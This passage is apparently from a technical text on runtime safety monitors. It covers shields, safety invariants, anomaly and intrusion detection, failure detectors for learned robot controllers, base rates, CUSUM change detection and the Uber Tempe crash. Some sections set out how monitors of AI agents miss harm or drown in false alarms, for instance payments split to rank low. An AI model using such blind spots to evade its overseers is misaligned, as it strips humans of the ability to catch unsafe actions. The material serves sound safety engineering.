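The software first marks every state with a gap below 2. It then marks every state from which all three actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. For example, it marks the states with a speed of 3 and a gap of 3 or 2, because even slowing down reduces the gap to 1 or 0, respectively. It then marks the state with a speed of 4 and a gap of 5, because even slowing down leads to a speed of 3 and a gap of 2, which is already marked. The unmarked states are the safe ones, and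 they are an example of a recoverable set.

Suppose the vehicle has a gap of 9 and a speed of 3.

| Action | Next state | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Gap 5, speed 4 | Blocks |
| Hold speed | Gap 6, speed 3 | Allows |
| Slow down | Gap 7, speed 2 | Allows |

A monitor that only compared the next gap with 2 would have allowed the vehicle to speed up, and the violation would have become unavoidable.

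Real environments also change on their own, so a shield that gives firm guarantees assumes the worst case. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system in safe states whatever the environment does. This makes the shield less transparent, because it also blocks actions that would have turned out well. Similarly, a driver who assumes that the car in front may brake hard at any moment leaves a gap that is usually larger than necessary.

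The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is right. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that someone has already built a suitable abstraction of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this step for small simulated grid worlds, such as one where the controller has to avoid lava on slippery ground. A single function call generates the model from the simulator, so the user does not have to write or even read it. The software then computes the shield once, before training begins. This is possible because the simulator's code defines how the world behaves. There is no such code for a road, so engineers have to supply the model themselves, and any mistake in it passes into the shield.

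### When the rule itself is wrong

The main objection to relying on invariants is that a monitor can be sound and transparent while enforcing an incomplete or mistaken rule, since both properties are relative to the stated rule. If the assistant may pay out no more than €10,000 a day, it can still send €9,000 to a fraudster without breaking the rule. Even a rule that looks complete may depend on an incomplete list. Schneider notes that the ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

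Defenders of invariants can argue that people can read, debate and test a stated rule, which they cannot do with the rules implicit in a neural network's weights. For example, a rule might require a vehicle to keep a minimum gap of 2 metres. A vehicle that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 20²/16 = 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A reviewer can therefore see that the 2-metre gap is far too short at that speed, and that the rule should compare the gap with the stopping distance.

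Schneider lists other ways to examine a rule: deriving its consequences by logic, trying it on particular scenarios, or building a prototype and watching how it behaves. Existing verification software can do much of this because it already handles the class of machines his monitors belong to. Engineers can also run a new rule over stored logs to see whether it flags the known accidents but not ordinary journeys.

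The reply is a strong reason to write safety rules down, but a review relies on assumptions of its own. On ice, the same vehicle might brake at only 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance would then be 100 metres, and a rule based on 25 metres would give false confidence. A review catches this only if someone thinks of ice, just as testing depends on someone thinking of the right scenarios.

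A rule also has to use categories that the sensors and software can recognise. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. A monitor that relied on those classifications to apply a rule about pedestrians would have ignored her whenever the software classified her as something else. A rule about objects of any kind would not depend on classification, but it would also make the vehicle brake for a drifting plastic bag.

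Schneider shows that several halting monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so adding a rule after each failure is technically easy. But in a moving vehicle, the rules may conflict. If one rule forbids leaving the lane and another requires a gap of 2 metres, the vehicle may have no permitted action when a load falls off the lorry in front. Reviewers can look for such conflicts and decide in advance which rule takes priority, but they have no comparable method for finding hazards that nobody has imagined or recorded.

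## Anomaly detection: noticing what no rule describes

An anomaly is a departure from a model of normal behaviour. Engineers usually build the model from records of past runs, and an anomaly detector flags whatever does not fit it, so nobody has to write a rule for each fault. For example, the payment assistant can send €9,000 to a fraudster without exceeding its daily limit. But a detector could flag the transfer if the company has never paid this account before and its payments are usually below €1,000.

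The same detector would flag a €9,000 payment to an emergency plumber on the night a pipe bursts. An anomalous case is one that differs from past data, and it is unsafe only if it could lead to harm. The delivery vehicle's situation can be anomalous, unsafe, both or neither.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The vehicle drives along a clear street at its usual speed | The vehicle passes parked cars so closely that an opening door would hit it, as the whole fleet has always done |
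| Anomalous | The vehicle crawls behind a carnival parade | The vehicle brakes on ice and slows at a quarter of the usual rate |

A detector that works perfectly flags both cases in the bottom row, so it raises a false alarm for the parade, and it misses the danger from the parked cars. More data would help with the parade, because a model trained on enough parades would treat them as normal. But it would make the danger from the parked cars harder to detect, because every uneventful journey past them adds to the evidence that the narrow gap is normal. A safety invariant that sets a minimum side clearance would catch this case, if its designers had considered that a car door might open.

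What counts as an anomaly also depends on the data used to build the model. The first snowfall is an anomaly if engineers use only summer journeys, but it may not be if they also include last winter's, even though the road is equally slippery in both cases.

### Intrusion detection

Computer security specialists were among the first to look for anomalies in logs. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed an early design for a client whose computers already kept audit records, mainly for accounting. The design would use these records to establish a normal range for each user and report sessions that fell outside it.

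One target of anomaly detection was the masquerader, who logs in with someone else's name and password. The computer cannot tell this person from the real user at login. But the masquerader's activity is added to the real user's, so the account may show logins at odd hours, use of unfamiliar files or unusually large amounts of data.

To compare login times, the study counts a user's logins in each hour of two different days, A and B, and adds up the squared differences:

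score = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)², for the hours i = 1 to 24

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, and the study would have reported those with 107 and 41 for a closer look. A high score could mean a masquerader or just irregular working habits. The test is useless for someone who works at all hours, because no login time is abnormal for them.

Another test compares a session with earlier sessions that used the same files and reports any quantity, such as connection time, that is more than 2.58 standard deviations from its average. The study places such values "in the five percent range", but the correct figure is about one percent if the quantity follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the distribution is unknown, the only guarantee, from Chebyshev's inequality, is that at most 1/d² of values lie more than d standard deviations from the average. For d = 2.58 that limit is 15 percent,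 so a threshold that looks strict may produce many false alarms.

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned the idea into a general design that used Chebyshev's bound. Anderson's prototype processed audit records once a day, whereas Denning's system would compare each one with statistical profiles as it arrived and generate an anomaly record if it did not fit. The design rests on the hypothesis that someone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally.

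Anderson's study had already described how employees who misuse their own access may leave audit records that look normal, and how an intruder who controls the whole machine can avoid leaving any. In *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, Lunt (1988) nevertheless considered automated analysis necessary, because no combination of technologies could stop legitimate users from abusing their authority and there was too much audit data to search by hand.

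By 2010, researchers had proposed many such detectors, but few organisations relied on them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. Machine learning works well when it has examples of everything it must recognise, as a spam filter has of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity. Network traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and each one takes up an analyst's time.

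Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between the detector's result and what the operator needs to know. A large transfer at night may be stolen data or a new backup schedule, but the detector flags it only as unusual. Local policy also matters, since a file-sharing program may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a bank. They advised developers to decide which attacks they are looking for and explain why the chosen measurements should reveal them. This requires some of the work that anomaly detection was supposed to avoid, but it helps the operator understand what an alarm means.

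### How detectors measure a departure

For a single quantity, a detector can count standard deviations from the average, as Anderson's did. For several quantities together, it also matters how they vary with one another. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new reading, a list of numbers, and μ is the list of each quantity's average in the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each quantity varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

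Suppose the delivery vehicle's average speed in traffic is 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 4, and its average gap to the car ahead is 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 8. The vehicle usually leaves a larger gap when it drives faster, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two.

| Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 28 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 12 | 3.2 |
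| 10 | 44 | 5.0 |

In the first two readings, speed and gap are each one standard deviation from their averages, so separate checks on the two quantities would treat the readings alike. Their Mahalanobis distances differ because driving faster with a smaller gap goes against the usual pattern. But the last reading has the largest distance, even though the vehicle has left more room than usual and is safer than in either of the others.

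A camera image has so many pixels that distances between raw images mean little. Engineers therefore often apply the formula to a network's features, the numbers its later layers compute from the image. They may calculate a separate average for each class, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and use the distance to the closest one. The formula works best if normal data form a single rounded cloud around each average. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the most similar training examples, but it has to store and search a set of examples.

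Another approach uses the error of a model trained on normal data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. After training on ordinary street scenes, it should reconstruct similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector can use the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² as its score, where x is the input and x̂ is the reconstruction. The detector will miss an unfamiliar scene if the autoencoder reconstructs it well too.

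A detector can also predict the next reading and compare it with the measurement. If the vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its speed should be 16 metres per second after half a second. On ice, where it slows at only 2 metres per second squared, the measured speed is 19. The error of 3 metres per second justifies an alarm even if nobody has written a rule about ice. Worn brakes could produce the same error, so the detector would not identify the cause.

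An activation monitor examines neuron values inside the network that interprets the camera images. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues designed one called Outside-the-Box. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value that each chosen neuron took on the training images. Suppose one neuron ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 for pedestrians and another from 1.1 to 3.0. If the network labels a new image "pedestrian" while these neurons have the values 0.5 and 4.2, the monitor rejects the label because 4.2 is outside the second neuron's range. In its simplest form, the monitor accepts any combination of values within the ranges, even one that never occurred in training.

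Monitors can also examine the network's outputs over time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor for object detectors that flags labels of an unusual size or position, objects that suddenly disappear, and labels that flip from one class to another. In Tempe, such a monitor could have raised an alarm when the system repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg, without having to classify her correctly itself.

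### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Neural networks tend to be more accurate on data that resemble their training data. Many researchers have therefore built monitors that look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is only a substitute for the real task, which is to catch the network's errors. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct:

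D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor would accept every input that the network answers correctly and reject the rest. The correctly answered inputs overlap only partly with those that resemble the training data, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

It is also unclear when an input becomes unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classified 93.7 percent of its test images correctly and brightened the images in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4 percent at twice the original brightness, 55.2 percent at three times and 37.9 percent at four times. These figures don't show at what brightness the images leave the distribution.

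Suppose someone draws the line just below twice the brightness and has a detector that applies it perfectly. With the accuracies above, 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened ones would give this result:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, all accepted | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened images, all rejected | 804 | 196 |

The detector makes no mistakes at its own task, yet it lets through 63 of the network's 259 errors and discards 804 correct answers.

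Guérin and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. In the most favourable case, the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, so every answer about them was wrong and the detector was always right to reject them. Even then, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images. The detector missed more when the images had been distorted or when an attacker had altered them to mislead the network.

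The choice of test also affected which of six real monitors looked best. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from its out-of-distribution results. Guérin and colleagues modified it by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a few such outliers can stretch the monitor's accepted ranges considerably. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were justified.

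All these tests used small photographs and pictures of house numbers, so the percentages are little evidence of how well a monitor would work on a vehicle. The distinction has remained useful in later work. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, adopts it and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from.

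Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many out-of-distribution detection methods do not properly measure unfamiliarity. Some use the network's uncertainty, but a network can be uncertain about a familiar kind of image, such as a distant figure at dusk. Others use distance between features, but the network learned those features to separate its training classes, so they may not capture what is new about an image. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

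The 2026 work on monitoring approaches applies the distinction to aircraft that use cameras to land. It defines a model's scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate, which is less strict than requiring every answer to be correct. The looser definition suits a vehicle better, because mistaking a lorry for a bus is an error under the strict definition but does not change when the vehicle should brake.

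Unfamiliar inputs are also worth detecting because a developer can count a network's errors only on test data with known answers, and those counts may not apply in conditions that the tests left out. If the camera images stop resembling the test data, the operator has reason to distrust the test results, even if the network has made no mistakes so far. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses one software component to detect a change in a robot's inputs and identify which of seven types it is, and another to predict from this information whether the robot will fail.

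### Failure detectors for learned robot controllers

A robot arm that has learned from human demonstrations can fail in more ways than anyone can list. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show this with a controller that had to place a square on a peg. In different runs it let the square slip early or late, put it down at various angles, or never picked it up. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs.

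FAIL-Detect works in two stages. The first turns the robot's observations, its planned actions or both into a single score. Xu and colleagues compared several ways to do this, including random network distillation, which uses data from successful runs to train one network to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The trained network's error tends to grow on unfamiliar data. Xu and colleagues also introduced logpZO, which uses a model that converts observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. The model converts each new observation too, and the score is the squared distance between the result and zero. If the score is high, the observation probably doesn't resemble those from successful runs.

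In the second stage, the software compares the score with a threshold that changes over the course of the task, which it has set from other successful runs. Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier detectors, both in simulation and on real robots. One of their experiments also shows that an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure. A robot had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and neither condition had occurred in training. It usually failed but could still succeed.

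The difference between a new task and a failure matters more for vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Users expect them to attempt tasks that were not in the training data. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed at 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent of new ones. A detector that treated every new task as a failure would be wrong much of the time.

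The SAFE detector instead uses activations from the last layer of the model. In one set of simulated tasks, the activations moved into the same region whenever a run was failing, regardless of the task. In one run, they entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot. A small network converts the activations into a failure score. It learns from both successful and failed runs, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector, and someone has to collect failed runs before training it.

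The usual way to compare such detectors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 percent. These are averages from SAFE's simulated tests:

| Detector | AUROC on familiar tasks | AUROC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.5% |
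| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Random network distillation | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| logpZO, from FAIL-Detect | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 81.4% | 78.0% |

SAFE has almost no advantage over the other detectors on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it loses about 3 percentage points, while the others lose between 7 and 13. These are averages across four combinations of model and simulator, but in two of them some other detectors matched or beat SAFE on new tasks.

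Other detectors compare a robot's successive plans. A robot typically plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. If they differ sharply where they overlap, the controller may be behaving erratically. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes a detector of this type, called STAC, that caught 99 percent of erratic failures in one set of tests. But a robot can also fail while its plans remain consistent, for instance by making no progress in closing a box. The thesis therefore pairs STAC with a vision-language model that assesses progress from video.

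*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares the actions of several slightly altered copies of the controller. The method's AUROC averaged 86.6 percent over 12 groups of simulated tasks, compared with 81.4 percent for the usual method of sampling several actions from one copy. The largest gain, from 48.4 to 64.0 percent, was in a group of tasks with objects in new positions. Detectors based on unfamiliar features gave very uneven results. The paper's explanation is that successful runs can also look unlike the training data, which fits Guérin and colleagues' argument.

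*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence without needing data from failed runs. It raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features or the inconsistency between successive plans is too high. In tests on six real tasks and in simulation, it often did better than detectors that need much more computation.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports how often seven detectors raised alarms, which an AUROC does not show. On a sorting task, a detector based on clustering caught 93 percent of failures but also flagged 80 percent of successful runs. FAIL-Detect's logpZO caught 57 percent of failures and flagged 23 percent of successes. The paper's own method, FIPER, which combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the next actions, caught 75 percent and flagged 43 percent. STAC caught only 9 percent of failures.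 On a stacking task, the clustering detector caught every failure, flagged about half of the successes, and was more accurate overall than logpZO. A developer therefore cannot assume that the ranking of detectors on one task will hold for another.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates how much of a controller's uncertainty comes from gaps in its training. In a comparison that followed FIPER's test procedure, it gave the right verdict for 79.4 percent of runs, the best result, on nine simulated tasks that were new to the detector's tests. On average, its alarms came after 47 percent of the maximum time for a run. The robot succeeded at each task 30 to 70 percent of the time, so a detector that always gave the same verdict could be right in up to 70 percent of runs on a single task.

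All these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will cause harm. A robot can fold a towel badly without hurting anyone, or knock a glass off the table and still fold the towel perfectly.

### New conditions and real robots

A detector can also lose accuracy when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) found that new visual conditions or a reworded instruction can shift the scores of detectors like SAFE, so a threshold set under the original conditions no longer fits and warnings come late or not at all. It improves on SAFE by training the detector on deliberately altered images and instructions. *FailBench* (2026), which compares thirteen detectors that judge recorded runs, describes reliability under such changes as an open problem. It also criticises benchmarks that cover only one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure.

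Many of the results above come from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model that cannot process language scored at or near the best published results on LIBERO, although the tasks come with written instructions. The study tested controllers rather than failure detectors, but a detector trained only on LIBERO runs may also have learned shortcuts that would not work elsewhere.

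Failures can also be easier to detect in simulation because the robot keeps running after it fails. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports AUROCs of 70 and 60 percent for one type of activation monitor on two tasks with a physical robot, compared with medians of 86 to 100 percent in simulation with equally few training runs. The paper attributes the difference to how long the recording continues after a failure begins. A simulated robot carries on until its time runs out, so about 65 percent of the recording of a failed run shows the robot already failing. On the physical robot, an operator stepped in after about two seconds, so the share was only 9 to 14 percent. The high scores in simulation may therefore come partly from recognising failures long after they began, when a warning would be of little use.

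Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for warning signs in the steps before a failure. They partly blocked a simulated robot's view, which reduced its success rate from 57 to 17 percent, and trained a simple monitor on activations from one layer of the controller. Within the failed runs, the monitor distinguished the steps leading up to a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 97.2 percent, while disagreement between actions did no better than guessing. However, they trained and tested the monitor on the same tasks and starting positions, and the AUROC fell to 68.9 percent when they shook the camera instead of blocking its view. The monitor also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run when the view was undisturbed.

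## False alarms, rare faults and detection delay

A monitor that is right 99 percent of the time can still raise mostly false alarms if the fault it looks for is rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test. One person in 10,000 has the disease, and the test is correct for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The share of people who have the disease is the base rate, and overlooking it is the base-rate fallacy.

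The same numbers can apply to a monitor for payment assistants. Suppose the assistants carry out a million actions, of which one in 10,000 is unsafe, and the monitor misses 1 percent of the unsafe actions and raises false alarms on 1 percent of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

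Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is about 1 percent. If p is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

share of alarms that are real = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

Half of the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal:

f = p(1 − m) / (1 − p) = 0.0001 × 0.99 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001

The monitor must therefore flag no more than about one safe action in 10,000, a hundredth of the earlier rate. Reducing the miss rate to zero instead would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.98 to 0.99 percent. Even if the monitor raises no false alarms in testing, a developer needs to test it on about 30,000 independent safe actions to be 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate is below one in 10,000.

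Axelsson's example is a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Under these assumptions, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66 percent of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58 percent if it catches 70 percent of them. Axelsson compared that false-alarm rate with published test results and found that the anomaly detectors produced false alarms at at least ten times that rate. Some detectors that had learned or been given the patterns of known attacks came close to the one-in-100,000 rate.

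Detectors can look much better in tests than in use, because tests usually contain many failures. On the robot sorting task, FIPER caught 75 percent of failures but also flagged 43 percent of successes. At those rates, about 64 percent of alarms are real if half of all runs fail, but only about one alarm in 5,700 is real if one run in 10,000 fails.

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit, such as per check or per hour. A vehicle monitor that checks ten times a second and raises one false alarm in 10,000 checks would raise one about every 17 minutes. Combining successive readings before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays detection.

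### The cumulative-sum test

One detector compares the delivery vehicle's predicted and measured speeds during braking. On a good road, the error varies around zero. On a slightly slippery road, the average error rises by one standard deviation. A single reading is weak evidence of this change, because errors of that size are common on good roads too.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive readings. It needs two probability distributions, f₀ for readings in normal operation and f₁ for readings after the fault begins. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, give the update rule for the running score Z, which starts at zero:

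Zₙ = max(0, Zₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)))

The logarithm is positive if the new reading xₙ is more likely with the fault than without it, and negative if it is less likely. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. The score cannot fall below zero. Otherwise, a long period of normal driving could make the score so negative that evidence of a fault would first have to bring it back up to zero.

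If both distributions are bell curves of the same width and the fault shifts the average by one standard deviation, the logarithm is x − 0.5, where x is measured in standard deviations. In this example, the road becomes slippery after the fourth reading.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
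| Score Z | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The eighth error is small enough to be normal, but the score keeps most of the evidence from the readings before it. A test that checked each reading separately against a limit would lose that evidence.

The speed at which the score rises depends on how different the two distributions are. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

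D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) dx

This is the average amount each reading adds to the sum of logarithms once the fault has begun. It is zero if the distributions are identical, in which case no test can tell them apart. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages differ by d standard deviations, it is d²/2, which is 0.5 here.

Flynn and Yoo show that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least eʰ, and that the average delay after a fault is approximately h/D. To get at least a million observations between false alarms on average, engineers can set h to the natural logarithm of a million, which is 13.8. If D is 0.5, the delay is then about 28 samples. At ten samples a second, that is about 2.8 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels about 55 metres.

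| Shift in standard deviations | Divergence | Samples before the alarm | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 111 | 11 s | 221 m |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 2.8 s | 55 m |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.7 s | 14 m |

These are approximations. Flynn and Yoo also give an upper bound on the worst-case average delay, which comes to about 32 samples for a shift of one standard deviation.

The vehicle collects a million observations in 28 hours, so even at one false alarm per million observations, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving at the same time could have one every 100 seconds. False alarms fall much faster than the delay grows. Making them ten times rarer adds only 4.6 samples to the delay, or about nine metres of travel. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows the same pattern in simulations of a related test, with the same shift of one standard deviation. The probability of an alarm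 before the change fell from 12 percent to 0.00056 percent, while the average delay only quadrupled, from about 7 samples to 28.

Better software cannot remove this delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Gary Lorden's work, reports that he proved in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms must be very rare. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports later proofs that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure of worst-case delay. To shorten the delay without causing more false alarms, engineers need more informative or more frequent measurements.

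These results assume that successive readings are independent and that engineers know both distributions. If a bump in the road disturbs ten readings in a row, the score counts one event as ten pieces of evidence, and false alarms may become more frequent than the formula allows. Sampling faster does not help if the extra readings repeat the same disturbance.

Engineers also rarely know how readings will look after a fault they have not yet seen. Flynn and Yoo therefore designed a version that compares new readings with stored normal ones and does not need f₁, the distribution of readings after the fault. In one illustration, the data changed at observation 200. The standard test, which was given both distributions, raised an alarm at observation 212, and their version raised one at 225. These were single runs with different thresholds, so they give only a rough idea of how much longer detection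 takes when the fault is not known in advance.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to a language model that starts to make things up. It estimates a divergence of about 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word). If one false alarm per 100 tokens is acceptable, the minimum delay is only about 1.3 tokens. At that rate, however, a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average, so a reader would need a much stricter limit.

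### The Tempe crash

To avoid false alarms, engineers may delay the system's response as well as the alarm. Uber did this in the test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software interpreted Herzberg | What happened in the car |
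|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency but suppressed braking |
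| 0.2 | Still a bicycle in the car's path | Suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator took the wheel |

CUSUM detects changes quickly because it carries evidence over from one reading to the next. By contrast, whenever Uber's software changed an object's classification, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. As a result, it repeatedly treated a person crossing the road as a new object, even though it had several seconds of data on her. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

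The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

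Uber had reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Real emergencies are rare, so most of the emergencies that even a good detector reports may be false, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false alarms. It accepts that a momentary delay in braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concludes that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

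The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could have reduced that risk, but it was inactive during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

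Uber relied instead on the operator, who looked towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had done too little to counter automation complacency, the loss of attention that often develops when people supervise a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

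After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

### Alarm fatigue and its remedies

People who receive many false alarms may stop taking any alarm seriously, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Axelsson had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device long before half its alarms are false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

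If each alarm in the payment example took five minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 840 hours to find 99 unsafe actions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71 percent experience burnout. They add that some alerts about AI agents require specialist knowledge. For instance, if an agent rejects a bank client, the reviewer may have to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

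One remedy is to use monitors in stages, so that a second monitor examines only the actions the first one flagged, and people see only what both flag. If the second also has error rates of 1 percent, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it passes on 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. About half of the remaining alarms are then real. Staging can also save computation, because the check that needs more of it runs on few cases. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used staging to reduce the extra computation for its safety classifiers from 23 percent to about 1 percent.

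However, staging adds delay and another chance to miss an unsafe action. Independence between the monitors is also a strong assumption. If both react to unusually large payments, they will both flag the payment to the emergency plumber. If the second monitor dismissed only half of the first one's false alarms, 2 percent of the remaining alarms would be real.

Reviewers can also rank alarms by potential harm and start with the most serious. But they may never reach the alarms near the bottom, and a fraudster who knows this can split €9,000 into small payments so that each ranks low.

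Another approach is to set the threshold according to the cost of each kind of error. If F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a miss and q is the probability that the action is unsafe given the evidence, an alarm is worthwhile when

q > F / (F + M)

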